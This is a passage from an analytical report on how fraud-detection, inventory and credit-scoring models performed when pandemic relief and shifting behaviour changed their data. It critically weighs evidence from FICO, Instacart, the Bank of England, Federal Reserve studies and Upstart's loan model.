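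Some labels for retraining come from investigators, whose findings arrive quickly but cover only the cards that the system has already flagged as suspicious. Any other payment stays unlabelled until the customer disputes it or enough time has passed, perhaps a month, for the company to assume it was honest. The same group had already studied this delay in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015). Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the investigators' recent but unrepresentative labels and another on the older, representative ones, then averaged their probabilities. They report that importance weighting on the investigators' labels did not correct the bias.

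For the first few weeks after an abrupt change, nearly all the labels from the new conditions are for purchases that the old model flagged as suspicious. A refused payment may never get a correct label, because the customer has no charge to dispute.

### Changes by thieves and changes by customers

Both thieves and honest customers can make a fraud model out of date. Bayes' rule separates their effects. For a payment with inputs $x$,

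$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{fraud})}{P(x\mid\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Thieves change $P(x\mid\text{fraud})$ when they switch methods, and they have a reason to choose purchases that the model scores as safe. The model then usually misses more fraud, so recall falls. Customers change $P(x\mid\text{honest})$ when their habits change, and a lockdown can change the habits of millions of them in the same week. In the earlier grocery example, where only the honest orders multiplied, a model trained on the old orders would still catch the same frauds but raise far more false alarms.

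Fraud can also rise at the same time as customers' normal behaviour changes. *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that banks were seeing a sharp rise in fraud while their customers' normal patterns had been disrupted. A bank whose alerts doubled in April 2020 could not tell from the number of alerts alone how much of the increase was real fraud.

According to the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), in most studies researchers detect such a shift only after a classifier's results get worse, which they can measure only with fraud labels. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, developed a measure that doesn't need these labels. They took Belgian in-shop card payments from the 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier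 on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. $P(X)$ has changed if the classifier separates the days easily, but if it does no better than guessing, customers bought in much the same way on both days.

The days fell into four groups that almost perfectly matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. Adding each day's group as an input to a fraud model raised the average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.199 to 0.204, but the area fell in two of the five test weeks.

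A bank could have used this method in March 2020 to compare the previous day's payments with February's, although it detects only changes in $P(X)$. The shifts that Lucas and colleagues found recur every week or year, so they are a poor guide to how a fraud model would perform in a lockdown.

### What more false alarms do to a fraud team

Suppose a bank's fraud model flags 1% of honest online payments and almost no honest payments in shops. If 20% of honest payments are online, the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. If a lockdown raises the online share to 60%, the rate triples to 0.6%, although the model still flags the same share of each type of honest payment.

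| | Before lockdown | During lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1,998 | 5,994 |
| Precision | 29% | 12% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |

Recall is the same in both periods, but the investigators now have 6,794 alerts instead of 2,798. If they still have time for only 2,798 and choose them at random, they will find about 330 of the frauds. They would probably find more by starting with the highest scores. If the bank refuses every flagged payment instead of investigating it, it turns away three times as many honest purchases as before.

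### FICO and Featurespace

In *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*, a Reuters report by Dave (2022), the US company FICO says it came close to a failure of this kind early in the pandemic. Some 9,000 financial institutions use its software to look for fraud on 2 billion cards. The software scores each payment from 1 to 999, with a higher score meaning that fraud is more likely. It was set up for a world where people made more purchases in shops than online, and online spending had historically been more prone to fraud. When shopping moved online, scores rose as if fraud had increased. Banks that acted on the scores would have refused millions of legitimate purchases.

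FICO says that few customers had a purchase refused in the end. The surge in online purchases set off automatic alarms, and a team of 20 analysts who monitor the software recommended temporary changes. Scott Zoldi, the company's chief analytics officer, told Reuters that habits were changing too fast to rewrite the system, so FICO advised its US clients to review and reject only payments that scored above 900, up from 850. Zoldi said this spared them from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments above the old threshold.

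In the example above, removing 67% of the false alarms leaves 1,978, almost exactly the number before the lockdown. A bank can raise a threshold immediately because this needs no new labels. However, frauds scoring between 850 and 900 no longer trigger an alert, and FICO's account does not include their number. If they were 100 of the 800 frauds in the example, recall would drop to 70% and precision would recover to 26%.

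Zoldi also said that in the first six months of the pandemic clients detected 25% more of total US fraud than expected, and 60% more in the UK. A higher threshold could help investigators find more of the flagged frauds by removing false alarms from their queue, though it cannot flag frauds that a lower one missed. The increase is weak evidence that the new threshold worked, because thieves may also have used methods that were easier to detect, and the report does not explain how FICO calculated the expected figure.

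Heaven (2020), in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that Featurespace, a British company that sells fraud detection, revised its models of customer behaviour to allow for surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies, which would previously have triggered alerts. This correction is more precise than raising the threshold for every payment, which cannot fix scores that have risen more for some goods than for others. But somebody has to decide which new habits are innocent, and the revised models may miss thieves who buy the same goods.

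Both companies had little time to react. COVID-19 products took less than a week at the end of February to fill the ten most popular Amazon searches in several countries, according to the opening of Heaven's article, which the Benton Institute reproduced.

### Instacart's stock predictions

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a particular shop will have an item in stock. The model's labels come from the workers who collect orders and mark each item as found or not found, so Instacart can learn whether a prediction was right much sooner than a bank can learn whether a payment was fraudulent.

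In *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, Vanian (2020) reported in Fortune that Instacart's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Customers had suddenly emptied the shelves of toilet paper, wipes, eggs and other staples. This looks like concept shift, because the same item in the same shop was now much less likely to be in stock.

The company had trained its model on several weeks of records. It cut this to ten days at most, which left fewer but more recent records. It also began updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By early June, the accuracy measure was back to about 85%. If the measure is the share of correct predictions, the error rate had risen from 7% to 39% and then fallen to about 15%, still about twice its old level.

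Instacart made several changes at about the same time, and Vanian reports no separate test of each, so the recovery cannot be confidently credited to the shorter training window. Shops may also have become easier to predict as panic buying eased. Running the old model alongside the new one on the same orders would have tested whether the new model was more accurate. The accuracy measure is not clearly defined either. If it counts how often workers find the items that the model expected them to find, it misses cases where the model wrongly treats an item as out of stock.

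Instacart later also cited supply-chain disruption and labour shortages, which made stock levels fluctuate rapidly, and said that its model's architecture at the time had difficulty keeping up. So old training data may have been only part of the problem. If stock levels are harder to predict because they have become more erratic, even a model trained on yesterday's records will do worse than before.

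### Who reports a failure, and why

These accounts are good evidence that models in commercial use developed problems within weeks, and they describe how, but they are much weaker evidence of how common or serious those problems were. Journalists can report only the cases they hear about, and they rarely write about models that kept working. FICO and Featurespace also sell fraud detection, so they benefit commercially from stories in which their staff spotted the problem in time.

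Dave also reports that Zillow, a US property company, wrote down $304 million in November 2021 on homes it had bought for more than it could resell them for. Zillow had relied on an algorithm to forecast prices, and said the AI could not keep pace with rapid and unprecedented market swings. That may be true, but a company that has lost money has a reason to blame the market rather than its own decisions about how much to trust the forecasts.

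A model can also fail in a turbulent year for more ordinary reasons, such as bad data. Unity, which makes software for video games, estimated in May 2022 that problems with its advertising tool would cost it $110 million in sales that year. The company said one cause was that the system had learned from corrupted data. Without access to the records, an outsider would find it hard to tell such a fault from a change in customers' behaviour.

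The reports also don't compare machine-learning models with simpler ones. FICO's software overreacted to online shopping, but a hand-written rule that treated online purchases as risky would have done the same.

### The Bank of England's survey

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report answers from 26 banks in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*. These banks, 17 British and nine foreign with operations in the UK, held about 88% of all UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models.

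The survey is better evidence of how common the problem was than a handful of press reports, because it covered most of the UK banking system, including all of the largest banks. Still, the 35% that reported worse models were only nine of the 26 banks. The 88% describes all the respondents together, so those nine may have been large or small. The 35% also counts banks rather than models, so a bank with one troubled model out of 50 could count the same as a bank where most models had failed.

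The banks assessed themselves, and could describe the effect only as small or large. The questionnaire listed "model performance" among possible issues with existing machine-learning and data-science applications, but had no questions about error rates or the type of model affected. The problem might have been in fraud detection at one bank and in lending at another, and might have concerned ranking, calibration or something else. August was also too early to know much about credit models, because a loan made in March had five months of repayment history and many borrowers had permission to postpone payments.

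Some of the other 17 banks probably had models that held up, but others may not have checked. Dave mentions surveys by FICO and the consultancy McKinsey in 2021, in which most organisations said they did not regularly monitor their AI programs after launching them. Those surveys were not limited to UK banks, which may monitor more closely than most organisations. If some banks did not check, 35% could be an underestimate. It could also be too high as a measure of serious failures, since it includes small effects.

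Bholat and colleagues say the decline was probably due to large movements in economic variables, such as rising unemployment, and to the suspension of mortgage payments. They add that traditional models also had to be recalibrated. The survey is therefore not evidence that machine learning did worse than older methods. A shorter Bank of England article, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), attributes the decline to a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or historical predictors alone. Both explanations are plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about causes.

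Half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important for their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About 35% also said they were more willing to take risks in machine-learning projects.

### A fraud model tested on later payments

None of these accounts follows one unchanged fraud model from before March 2020 to after it. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*. They used two datasets of online card payments from a major French bank, one covering 2018 and 2019 and the other 2020 and 2021. For each of two countries, they trained models on three quarters of the earlier data, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the later data.

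Their main supervised model was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. They compared it with eight anomaly detectors, which train only on honest payments and flag any payment that looks different. The table includes two of these detectors. ECOD looks for extreme values, and KNN measures a payment's distance from the most similar honest ones.

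| Model | Country | AUROC, earlier data | AUROC, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | A | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| LightGBM | B | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| ECOD | A | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ECOD | B | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| KNN | A | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| KNN | B | 0.66 | 0.49 |

LightGBM's ability to rank payments by risk, measured by AUROC, fell sharply in both countries. The area under its precision-recall curve fell even more, from 0.187 to 0.003 in country A and from 0.348 to 0.027 in country B. Part of the fall in precision-recall area could be due to rarer fraud, but Thimonier and colleagues keep the fraud rates confidential. Rarer fraud could not explain the fall in AUROC, and a drop from 0.90 to 0.66 is very large for a deployed model.

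The test can't show how much of this was due to the pandemic, because it has no cut at March 2020 and the later data run to the end of 2021, by which time thieves had had years to change their methods. The two datasets are independent, so differences in how the bank assembled them may also matter. The earlier score also comes from a random split, which tends to overstate a model's performance.

Ordinary drift is a useful comparison for the size of the drop. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, used more than 50 million online payments from 2018. They compared a neural network trained on 61 days of data and never updated with one retrained every day. Over 70 test days, all within about three months of the original training data, frauds made up 20.5% of the old model's top 100 alerts and 22.6% of the retrained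 model's. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.070 for the old model and 0.101 for the retrained one. A few months of ordinary drift therefore reduced performance, but much less than in the French data. However, the French test covers a gap of up to four years, and ordinary drift over that long could also be severe.

Thimonier and colleagues reason that if only fraudsters change their behaviour, an anomaly detector that models honest payments should stay useful, because new frauds will still look abnormal. But KNN, one such detector, fell to near-random ranking in both countries. This would be expected if honest customers had changed too, although a difference between the datasets could produce the same result. ECOD, another detector, hardly declined, but its ranking was poor to begin with.

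LightGBM declined the most, but its AUROC on the later payments was still higher than that of all eight anomaly detectors. A bank that had chosen a detector for its stability would have caught less fraud before 2020 and ranked payments no better afterwards. The study did not include a simpler supervised model, such as a logistic regression trained on the same labelled frauds, so it does not show whether such a model would have declined less.

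## Deployed credit models during and after pandemic relief

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, its highest level since the Great Depression. Yet missed loan payments, which had risen in earlier recessions, fell over the following year. Much of the difference came from government relief, which also altered the records that lenders use to score borrowers and train models.

### How relief changed credit data

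The CARES Act of March 2020 let people with government-backed mortgages pause or reduce their payments for a time, an arrangement called forbearance. Lenders did not mark these loans as delinquent on credit reports, according to *Keeping Borrowers Current in a Pandemic* (2021), an article on Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog. Most student loans went into forbearance automatically. The government also sent money to households and raised unemployment benefits, so many people who had lost their jobs could keep paying. Lockdowns left fewer ways to spend, and credit card balances fell.

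Transfers made borrowers less likely to miss payments, whereas forbearance could keep missed payments off credit records without making them less likely. A model trained on records from 2020 and 2021 therefore learns how often lenders reported missed payments under relief, which may be far less often than borrowers stopped paying. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021) reports that 13% of mortgage borrowers had spent at least a month in forbearance by March 2021, and about a third of them were still in it. More than 70% of those still in forbearance were making no payments. These nonpaying borrowers had good labels and made up about 2.9% of all mortgage borrowers, roughly three times the 0.9% whom credit reports showed as seriously delinquent.

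Relief also affected credit scores, which rank borrowers by risk using their credit records. The Equifax score in the studies below predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within 24 months. A lender can turn a score into a probability by checking how earlier borrowers with the same score repaid.

Suppose that before the pandemic 10% of borrowers with a score of 620 fell seriously behind, as did 11% of those with 610 and 16% of those with 580. Relief then lifts everyone at 580 to 620, but once relief ends they are as risky as before. If the old and new groups at 620 are the same size, 13% of them will fall behind, although the lender's old records imply 10%. This is a calibration error. The ranking is also wrong, because a borrower who rose from 580 scores higher than a safer one at 610. If relief had raised every score by 40 points, the ranking would still be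 right. A model that uses the score as an input can make both errors.

The calibration error can also change direction. During relief, fewer borrowers than expected fall behind on payments at every score. After relief ends, a lender that has adjusted its default probabilities to those months will expect too few defaults.

### Why scores rose

In *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?*, New York Fed economists followed mortgage borrowers from March 2020 to March 2021 using the Consumer Credit Panel, an anonymous 5% sample of Americans with credit records. They found that average credit scores rose by 14 points for borrowers who had taken forbearance and by 7 points for those who had not. Among subprime borrowers, with scores below 620, the average rise was 57 points. The economists explain that scoring formulas treated borrowers in forbearance as still paying, which most helps those with earlier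 missed payments. About 8% of borrowers were already behind when they entered forbearance, and lenders later reported the vast majority of them as current, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021).

The 57-point rise is hard to interpret because the article does not give the figure for an ordinary year. People with very low scores have often had recent financial trouble, and their scores tend to recover as it passes.

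In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a Boston Fed working paper, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) attribute only a small part of the rise in scores across the whole population to forbearance. They used the same panel but combined the records of people living together. The average household score was flat at about 712 before the pandemic, then rose by seven points between March and September 2020. Household scores rose by 16 points at the 5th percentile and hardly at all at the 95th.

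Kowalik and colleagues regressed each household's change in score from March to June 2020 on changes in its debts, with a separate regression for each type of loan. Credit card variables explained 20–25% of the variation in score changes between households, compared with 2–5% each for mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans. The most important card variable was utilisation, the share of the card limit that a household has borrowed. A fall of 10 percentage points in utilisation was associated with a rise of about nine points in the score. By their estimate, lower utilisation accounted for around 30% of the average score increase in the lowest tenth of households and 40–45% in the rest.

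Missing a first quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's credit score by 11 to 14 points in 2019, but by only about one point in 2020 if the lender still reported the loan as current. Forbearance therefore prevented a drop of 10 to 13 points for each household that needed it, but fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. Without forbearance, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points from March to June 2020, instead of 4.4.

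Lower utilisation thus explains much more of the rise than this protection does, but still less than half. The estimate for forbearance may also be too low, because it excludes student loans and covers only households that were up to date on their mortgages when the pandemic began. People who were already behind could gain more, because their lenders began to report them as current.

The New York Fed found larger credit-score gains for borrowers in forbearance, while Kowalik and colleagues found that non-payers gained 1.5 to 4.8 points less than payers, depending on their initial score. Differences in the samples and comparisons help to reconcile these results. The New York Fed's group included people who had been behind before March 2020 and many people with low scores, which generally rose more. Kowalik and colleagues excluded those who had been behind and compared households within the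 same quarter of the score distribution.

Neither study compared scores with later defaults, so neither measured ranking or calibration. The Boston results mostly show how the scoring formula responded to its inputs, which include utilisation. A household that paid off its card with a stimulus cheque would get a higher score whether or not it had become less likely to default over the next two years.

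### Whether higher scores still meant lower risk

Scores appear to have become less informative in the New York data. In March 2021, borrowers who had taken forbearance were delinquent on 5.8% of their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, according to Liberty Street Economics' *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021). This was one percentage point higher than a year earlier, while the rate for other mortgage borrowers was roughly flat. The scores of borrowers who had taken forbearance had risen more, yet these borrowers were doing worse on debts where forbearance did not hide missed payments.

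This suggests that the scores ranked borrowers less accurately, but does not prove it. Borrowers in forbearance had lower scores to begin with, and if their scores were still lower on average, the two groups were still in the right order even though the gap had narrowed. Borrowers in forbearance also tended to repay their other debts faster, so some of them had probably become safer.

In *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (September 2023), Sánchez and Mori of the St. Louis Fed identified people aged 20 to 64 in each quarter whose credit score had been below 600 three years earlier but above 600 one year earlier. They compared the share of this group that was at least 60 days behind on a credit card with the same share among all people. The two shares had followed similar paths since 2003, but the gap between them widened after the pandemic and stayed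 significantly wider than in the past.

Sánchez and Mori call this suggestive evidence that people whose scores improved during the pandemic were less financially stable than people whose scores improved in other periods. A common shock that doubled every borrower's risk could also widen the gap without changing how borrowers rank. For example, delinquency rates of 2% and 3% would become 4% and 6%, doubling the gap. This explanation is less likely because the comparison also covers the 2008 recession, when delinquencies rose sharply but the gap did not widen similarly.

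Their result therefore suggests that the scores ranked people less accurately. It does not measure calibration, because they had no predicted probabilities to compare with the outcomes. A more direct test would take people who scored 620 in 2021 and compare how many later fell behind in two groups: those who had scored 560 in 2019 and those who had been at 620 all along.

### Upstart before and after the stimulus

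Upstart is a US company that uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans. Banks make the loans and keep them or sell them to investors. In its preliminary 2020 prospectus for a stock-market listing, Upstart warned that its models had been developed during sustained economic growth and had "not yet been tested in down-cycle economic conditions". The company was founded in 2012 but grew quickly. It handled about 400,000 loans from 2017 to 2019, more than half of them in 2019, and none of the 2019 loans had 24 months of repayment history by March 2020.

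Upstart also stated in its prospectus that many new borrowers had little or no credit history, and that bad economic conditions had historically disproportionately affected such people. If so, a downturn could change the ranking of borrowers as well as the overall level of defaults. Companies list many risks in a prospectus for legal protection, so the warning is weak evidence about how the models would perform, but it shows that Upstart recognised the gap in the models' record.

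In 2020, unemployment soared but defaults on Upstart's loans were about 50% below expectations, according to an Upstart investor presentation (2022). Data from more decades might not have helped. Previous recessions had no stimulus on the scale of 2020's, and a model trained on them could have predicted even more defaults.

The presentation also gives returns for each vintage (the loans made in a given quarter). The first number in each cell below is the annual return Upstart had targeted, and the second is the return it expected as of July 2022 in its baseline forecast. These are company figures, before fees or other costs an investor might pay.

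| Year of loan | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.8% / 8.4% | 8.4% / 9.0% | 8.7% / 10.2% | 8.9% / 11.3% |
| 2019 | 9.0% / 12.3% | 8.1% / 12.4% | 7.6% / 11.7% | 7.4% / 11.3% |
| 2020 | 7.3% / 11.5% | 9.3% / 13.5% | 9.7% / 13.0% | 9.1% / 11.1% |
| 2021 | 8.4% / 8.2% | 7.7% / 5.0% | 7.7% / 3.5% | 7.5% / 3.3% |
| 2022 | 7.4% / 5.2% | | | |

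Every vintage from 2018 to 2020 was above target, and every one from 2021 onwards was below. The shortfall reached 4.2 percentage points for loans made in the second half of 2021. The vintage from the first quarter of 2021 was only just below its target and would have exceeded it in the company's optimistic forecast.

Girouard (2022), the company's chief executive at the time, wrote in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* that institutional investors had seen 12 vintages expected to overperform and five expected to underperform from 2018 to the end of 2021, but that period has only 16 quarters. The presentation published the same day has 17 vintages because it includes the first quarter of 2022. It also gives the 12 and five as counts for all loans on the platform, including those that banks kept. Girouard stated separately that all the banks' vintages were on course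 to meet or exceed their targets, so the loans sold to investors must have done worse than the table shows in the underperforming quarters.

Upstart calculated that someone who had invested equally in each of its 17 quarterly vintages could expect 9.8% a year. This average gives a lot of weight to early loans, because 2018 and 2019 account for eight of the vintages but only about a sixth of the nearly two million loans made from 2018 to 2021. The return on a typical loan could therefore have been well below 9.8%.

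Upstart described the later rise in defaults as expected, and attributed most of it to the end of stimulus and a change in the risk profile of its borrowers. Industry figures in the presentation support part of this explanation, showing that delinquencies on personal loans, credit cards and car loans fell rapidly in early 2021 and were back at or above their earlier levels in 2022. But if Upstart had fully allowed for the rise when it priced the 2021 loans, their returns would probably not have fallen so far short. One possible reason is that its model had by then learned from the unusually low defaults of 2020, but the presentation does not describe the training window, so this is a guess. Returns also depend on interest and early repayment, so they measure the model's calibration only indirectly.

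### The claim that ranking held

Girouard argued that a credit model's main job is to separate safe borrowers from risky ones, and that the economy can raise or lower all default rates. He was confident that Upstart's model had "never been more accurate". As evidence, he gave yearly default rates for loans made from 2018 to 2021, grouped first by Upstart's risk grade and then by FICO credit score.

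| Grouping | Safest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Riskiest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart grade | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| FICO score | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 10.7% |

The default rate in Upstart's riskiest grade is about 16 times the rate in its safest, while default rates across FICO groups differ by a factor of about three. Upstart divides the first ratio by the second to claim that its grades separate risk five times more than FICO scores do.

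The comparison favours Upstart because it covers only applicants who got a loan. Upstart's model probably approved applicants with low FICO scores only when their other data indicated lower risk, so these borrowers are safer than low-scoring applicants in general. This makes FICO scores look less informative than they would be across all applicants.

A bigger problem for the claim that ranking held is that the table pools four years, so a moderate decline in ranking after stimulus ended would hardly show. The table does rule out a complete collapse. About five-sixths of the loans date from 2020 and 2021. If the grades had contained no information in those years, the safest grade would have had a default rate of at least 3%, assuming a similar mix of grades each year, but the reported rate was 0.7%. The presentation also reports a rising AUROC from internal data. If that compares successive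 versions of the model, it shows that Upstart improved its model, not that any one version kept ranking borrowers well in new conditions.

The good results for banks don't settle whether the models still ranked borrowers correctly either, because banks tended to keep the safer loans. If the end of stimulus had doubled every default rate in the table, the rate would have risen by 0.7 percentage points in the safest grade and 11.5 in the riskiest. Investors holding the risky loans would then have taken most of the losses even if the models had ranked borrowers perfectly. The same pattern could also have arisen if the models had misranked risky borrowers relative to one another but still graded the safest correctly.

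The company's evidence is therefore consistent with its claim but does not test it. To test the claim, an outside researcher would need one fixed version of the model, its predictions for individual loans and the outcomes of those loans. The researcher could then calculate AUROC separately for loans repaid before, during and after stimulus.

### The Upstart Macro Index

Upstart now publishes a monthly estimate of how much the economy is affecting defaults, called the Upstart Macro Index. The index expresses this effect as a multiple of the default rate at a fixed baseline, which is the company's view of the long-run average (Upstart, 2026). A value of 1.25 means that economic conditions are making defaults 25% higher than at the baseline.

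A simple version of the idea is

$$P(\text{default}\mid x,t)=k_t\,m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the long-run risk of a borrower with inputs $x$, and $k_t$ is the index in month $t$. It is a multiplicative form of the common shock $u_t$ in the earlier theory. To estimate it, Upstart includes calendar time among the inputs of its personal-loan model, then compares the model's predictions for different dates. The model also uses early missed payments, so the company does not have to wait the three to five months between a first missed payment and a default.

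Upstart (2026) gave an index value of 1.39 for January 2026. The reading of November 3, 2026 was 1.53. By this estimate, a borrower with a long-run default risk of 6% would have a risk of about 9.2%. If the two readings are comparable and the index stayed at its November level, a loan priced on the January value would have a default risk about 10% higher than the risk used to price it.

Upstart says that it cannot accurately forecast economic conditions and that the index does not try to. The index measures the shock that has already happened, whereas the return on a new loan depends on shocks over the next few years. The index covers only Upstart's personal loans and may not apply to other borrowers. Upstart also revises past values when it changes its method, as it did in February 2026 for loans that it had partly written off.

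The estimate depends on how well the model controls for changes in borrowers. If applicants became riskier in ways the inputs do not capture, the index would count the extra defaults as an effect of the economy. The baseline is also uncertain, because a few years of loans give only a rough estimate of a long-run average.

Multiplying every borrower's risk by the same number also leaves their ranking unchanged, but Upstart's own figures suggest that the economy affects some groups more than others. In November 2025, its chief financial officer told analysts that the index was about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and quite a bit higher for people with credit scores in the low to mid-700s. If it was 1.6 for the higher-scoring group, a borrower in that group with a long-run risk of 4% would have a current risk of 6.4%, while a subprime borrower with a long-run risk of 5% and a multiplier of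 1.25 would have a current risk of 6.25%. A fixed model would wrongly rank the subprime borrower as riskier. Upstart says its model can adjust for separate groups of borrowers, so it might rank these two correctly, but only by changing its predictions as conditions change.

### A model that tightened too much in 2025

By 2025, Upstart had built its model to respond quickly to such changes. In the third quarter, the model approved fewer applicants, raised interest rates and sometimes reduced loan sizes. The conversion rate, the share of applications that became loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The index had risen by almost 0.2 points before falling again. Borrowers were also repaying loans early more often, which left less interest to cover defaults and led the model to set higher rates.

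The company made about 428,000 loans in the quarter. It would have made about 69,000 more from the same number of applications at the previous quarter's conversion rate. Some of the fall in the conversion rate came from marketing that attracted applicants who were less likely to get a loan, but executives attributed most of it to the model's conservative risk estimates.

Girouard said the model had detected signals and was moving quickly, "I think maybe overreacting." He saw its caution as a strength and preferred it to a model that reacts too little. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, called the response "a bit of a false negative" in hindsight. He attributed part of it to sampling error, because a model that follows the latest few months has less data. Upstart expected that changes to its method would halve the unwanted monthly variation.

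American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the quarter's loans totalled about $2.9 billion, against forecasts of $3.3 billion. John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation "confusing" and out of line with the overall market. David Scharf, an analyst at Citizens, thought the episode raised questions about how much Upstart's model differed from those of other machine-learning lenders.

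It was also too early to know whether the model had overreacted. Executives thought it had, largely because the risk signals had returned to normal within months. The loans from July 2025 will not have complete 24-month outcomes until July 2027, and the applicants the model rejected will never have an outcome on an Upstart loan. If the approved loans default much less than the model predicted, it overestimated their risk. Even then, some of the rejected applicants might have defaulted.

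The two episodes affected different groups. In 2021, loans were riskier than their prices reflected, so investors who bought them earned less than they had expected. In 2025, the model's conservative risk estimates reduced Upstart's fees to about 6%, or roughly $16 million, below its internal expectations. Some applicants also missed out on loans or paid more for them.

Gu again distinguished ranking from calibration, telling analysts that the model's measures of separation were the highest ever. Upstart reports separation as an advantage over its own "textbook" credit model. That advantage can also grow when the textbook model gets worse, so even an accurate figure would not show that the ranking by Upstart's model had been stable.

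### What shareholders allege

An investor, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart and four executives in a federal court in California on April 7, 2026. In the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), he alleges that they misled people who bought Upstart shares between May 14 and November 4, 2025. Upstart launched the model at issue, Model 22, in early May 2025. Dunn alleges that it frequently overreacted to negative economic signals and that the executives overstated its accuracy and its ability to increase approvals.

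In August 2025, Upstart raised its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion, and Dunn says the company attributed the increase to improvements from Model 22. In November it cut the forecast to $1.035 billion. Dunn argues that the August forecast was unreliable because the model was conservative. Banking Dive reports that the complaint also cites about $15 million of share sales by three of the executives during the period.

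These are one side's allegations, and the executives' November remarks that Dunn cites are more tentative than his account of them. Girouard said "maybe overreacting", which Dunn reports as a statement that the model had overreacted. Dunn also cites Gu's comment that the company was "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative early in the quarter, which is harder to reconcile with Girouard's description of a company that does not overrule its model. The legal question is whether executives misled investors, and answering it would not necessarily show how accurate the default predictions were.

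In an earlier suit, from May 2022, investors made almost the opposite complaint, alleging that Upstart's model could not "adequately account for macroeconomic factors", including rising interest rates (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop*, 2022).

### One lender and few shocks

Upstart's record shows that a lender with nearly two million loans can still both overestimate and underestimate the level of risk within two years. But those loans shared only a few shocks, mainly stimulus and its withdrawal, followed by high inflation and rising interest rates. The model has not yet been tested in a recession without stimulus.

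Because the company sells shares to the public and sells loans to investors, it has to explain disappointing results, whereas a private lender with similar errors might never disclose them. The company also chooses many of its own measures and has an interest in presenting them favorably. Its experience cannot show how often machine-learning lenders have these problems.

It also does not show that a simpler model would have done better. Delinquencies fell and then rose across the industry, and a traditional scorecard calibrated on loans from the 2010s would probably have predicted too many defaults in 2020 as well. To separate the effect of the method from that of the economy, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same old loans and test them on the same later ones.

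## Loan-level studies: training in one part of the credit cycle and testing in another

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a working paper from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), makes much the same comparison for US mortgages. Kiefer and Mayock trained a traditional model and a machine-learning model on loans from one year, then used both to predict defaults on loans from other years. Their data cover about 24 million mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, a period that included the end of a housing boom, a crash and a recovery.

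In a smaller test in 2012, An and colleagues fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003 and applied it to subprime mortgages from 2006. According to Kiefer and Mayock, it underpredicted defaults by about 40%. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) also found that a model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 underpredicted defaults on later loans. They blamed the growth in loan sales to investors, which gave lenders less reason to collect information that isn't recorded in the loan file.

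Both studies covered only mortgages that financial firms had packaged into bonds without government backing. That market collapsed around 2008, so the errors might have been specific to it. Kiefer and Mayock's data also include loans that banks kept and government-backed loans.

### Predicting one year's mortgage defaults from another's

A loan counts as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind, goes bankrupt or enters foreclosure, or if the lender writes the loan off. The default rate on home-purchase loans was 3.5% for those made in 2004, 11.8% for 2007 and 1.4% for 2015.

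The traditional model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability:

$$P(\text{default}\mid x)=\frac{e^{x\beta}}{1+e^{x\beta}}.$$

The inputs $x$ include the borrower's FICO credit score, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). A second version of the model adds local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the next 24 months. Kiefer and Mayock call this the "perfect foresight" version because no lender could have known these values in advance. It shows how well a lender could do with flawless economic forecasts.

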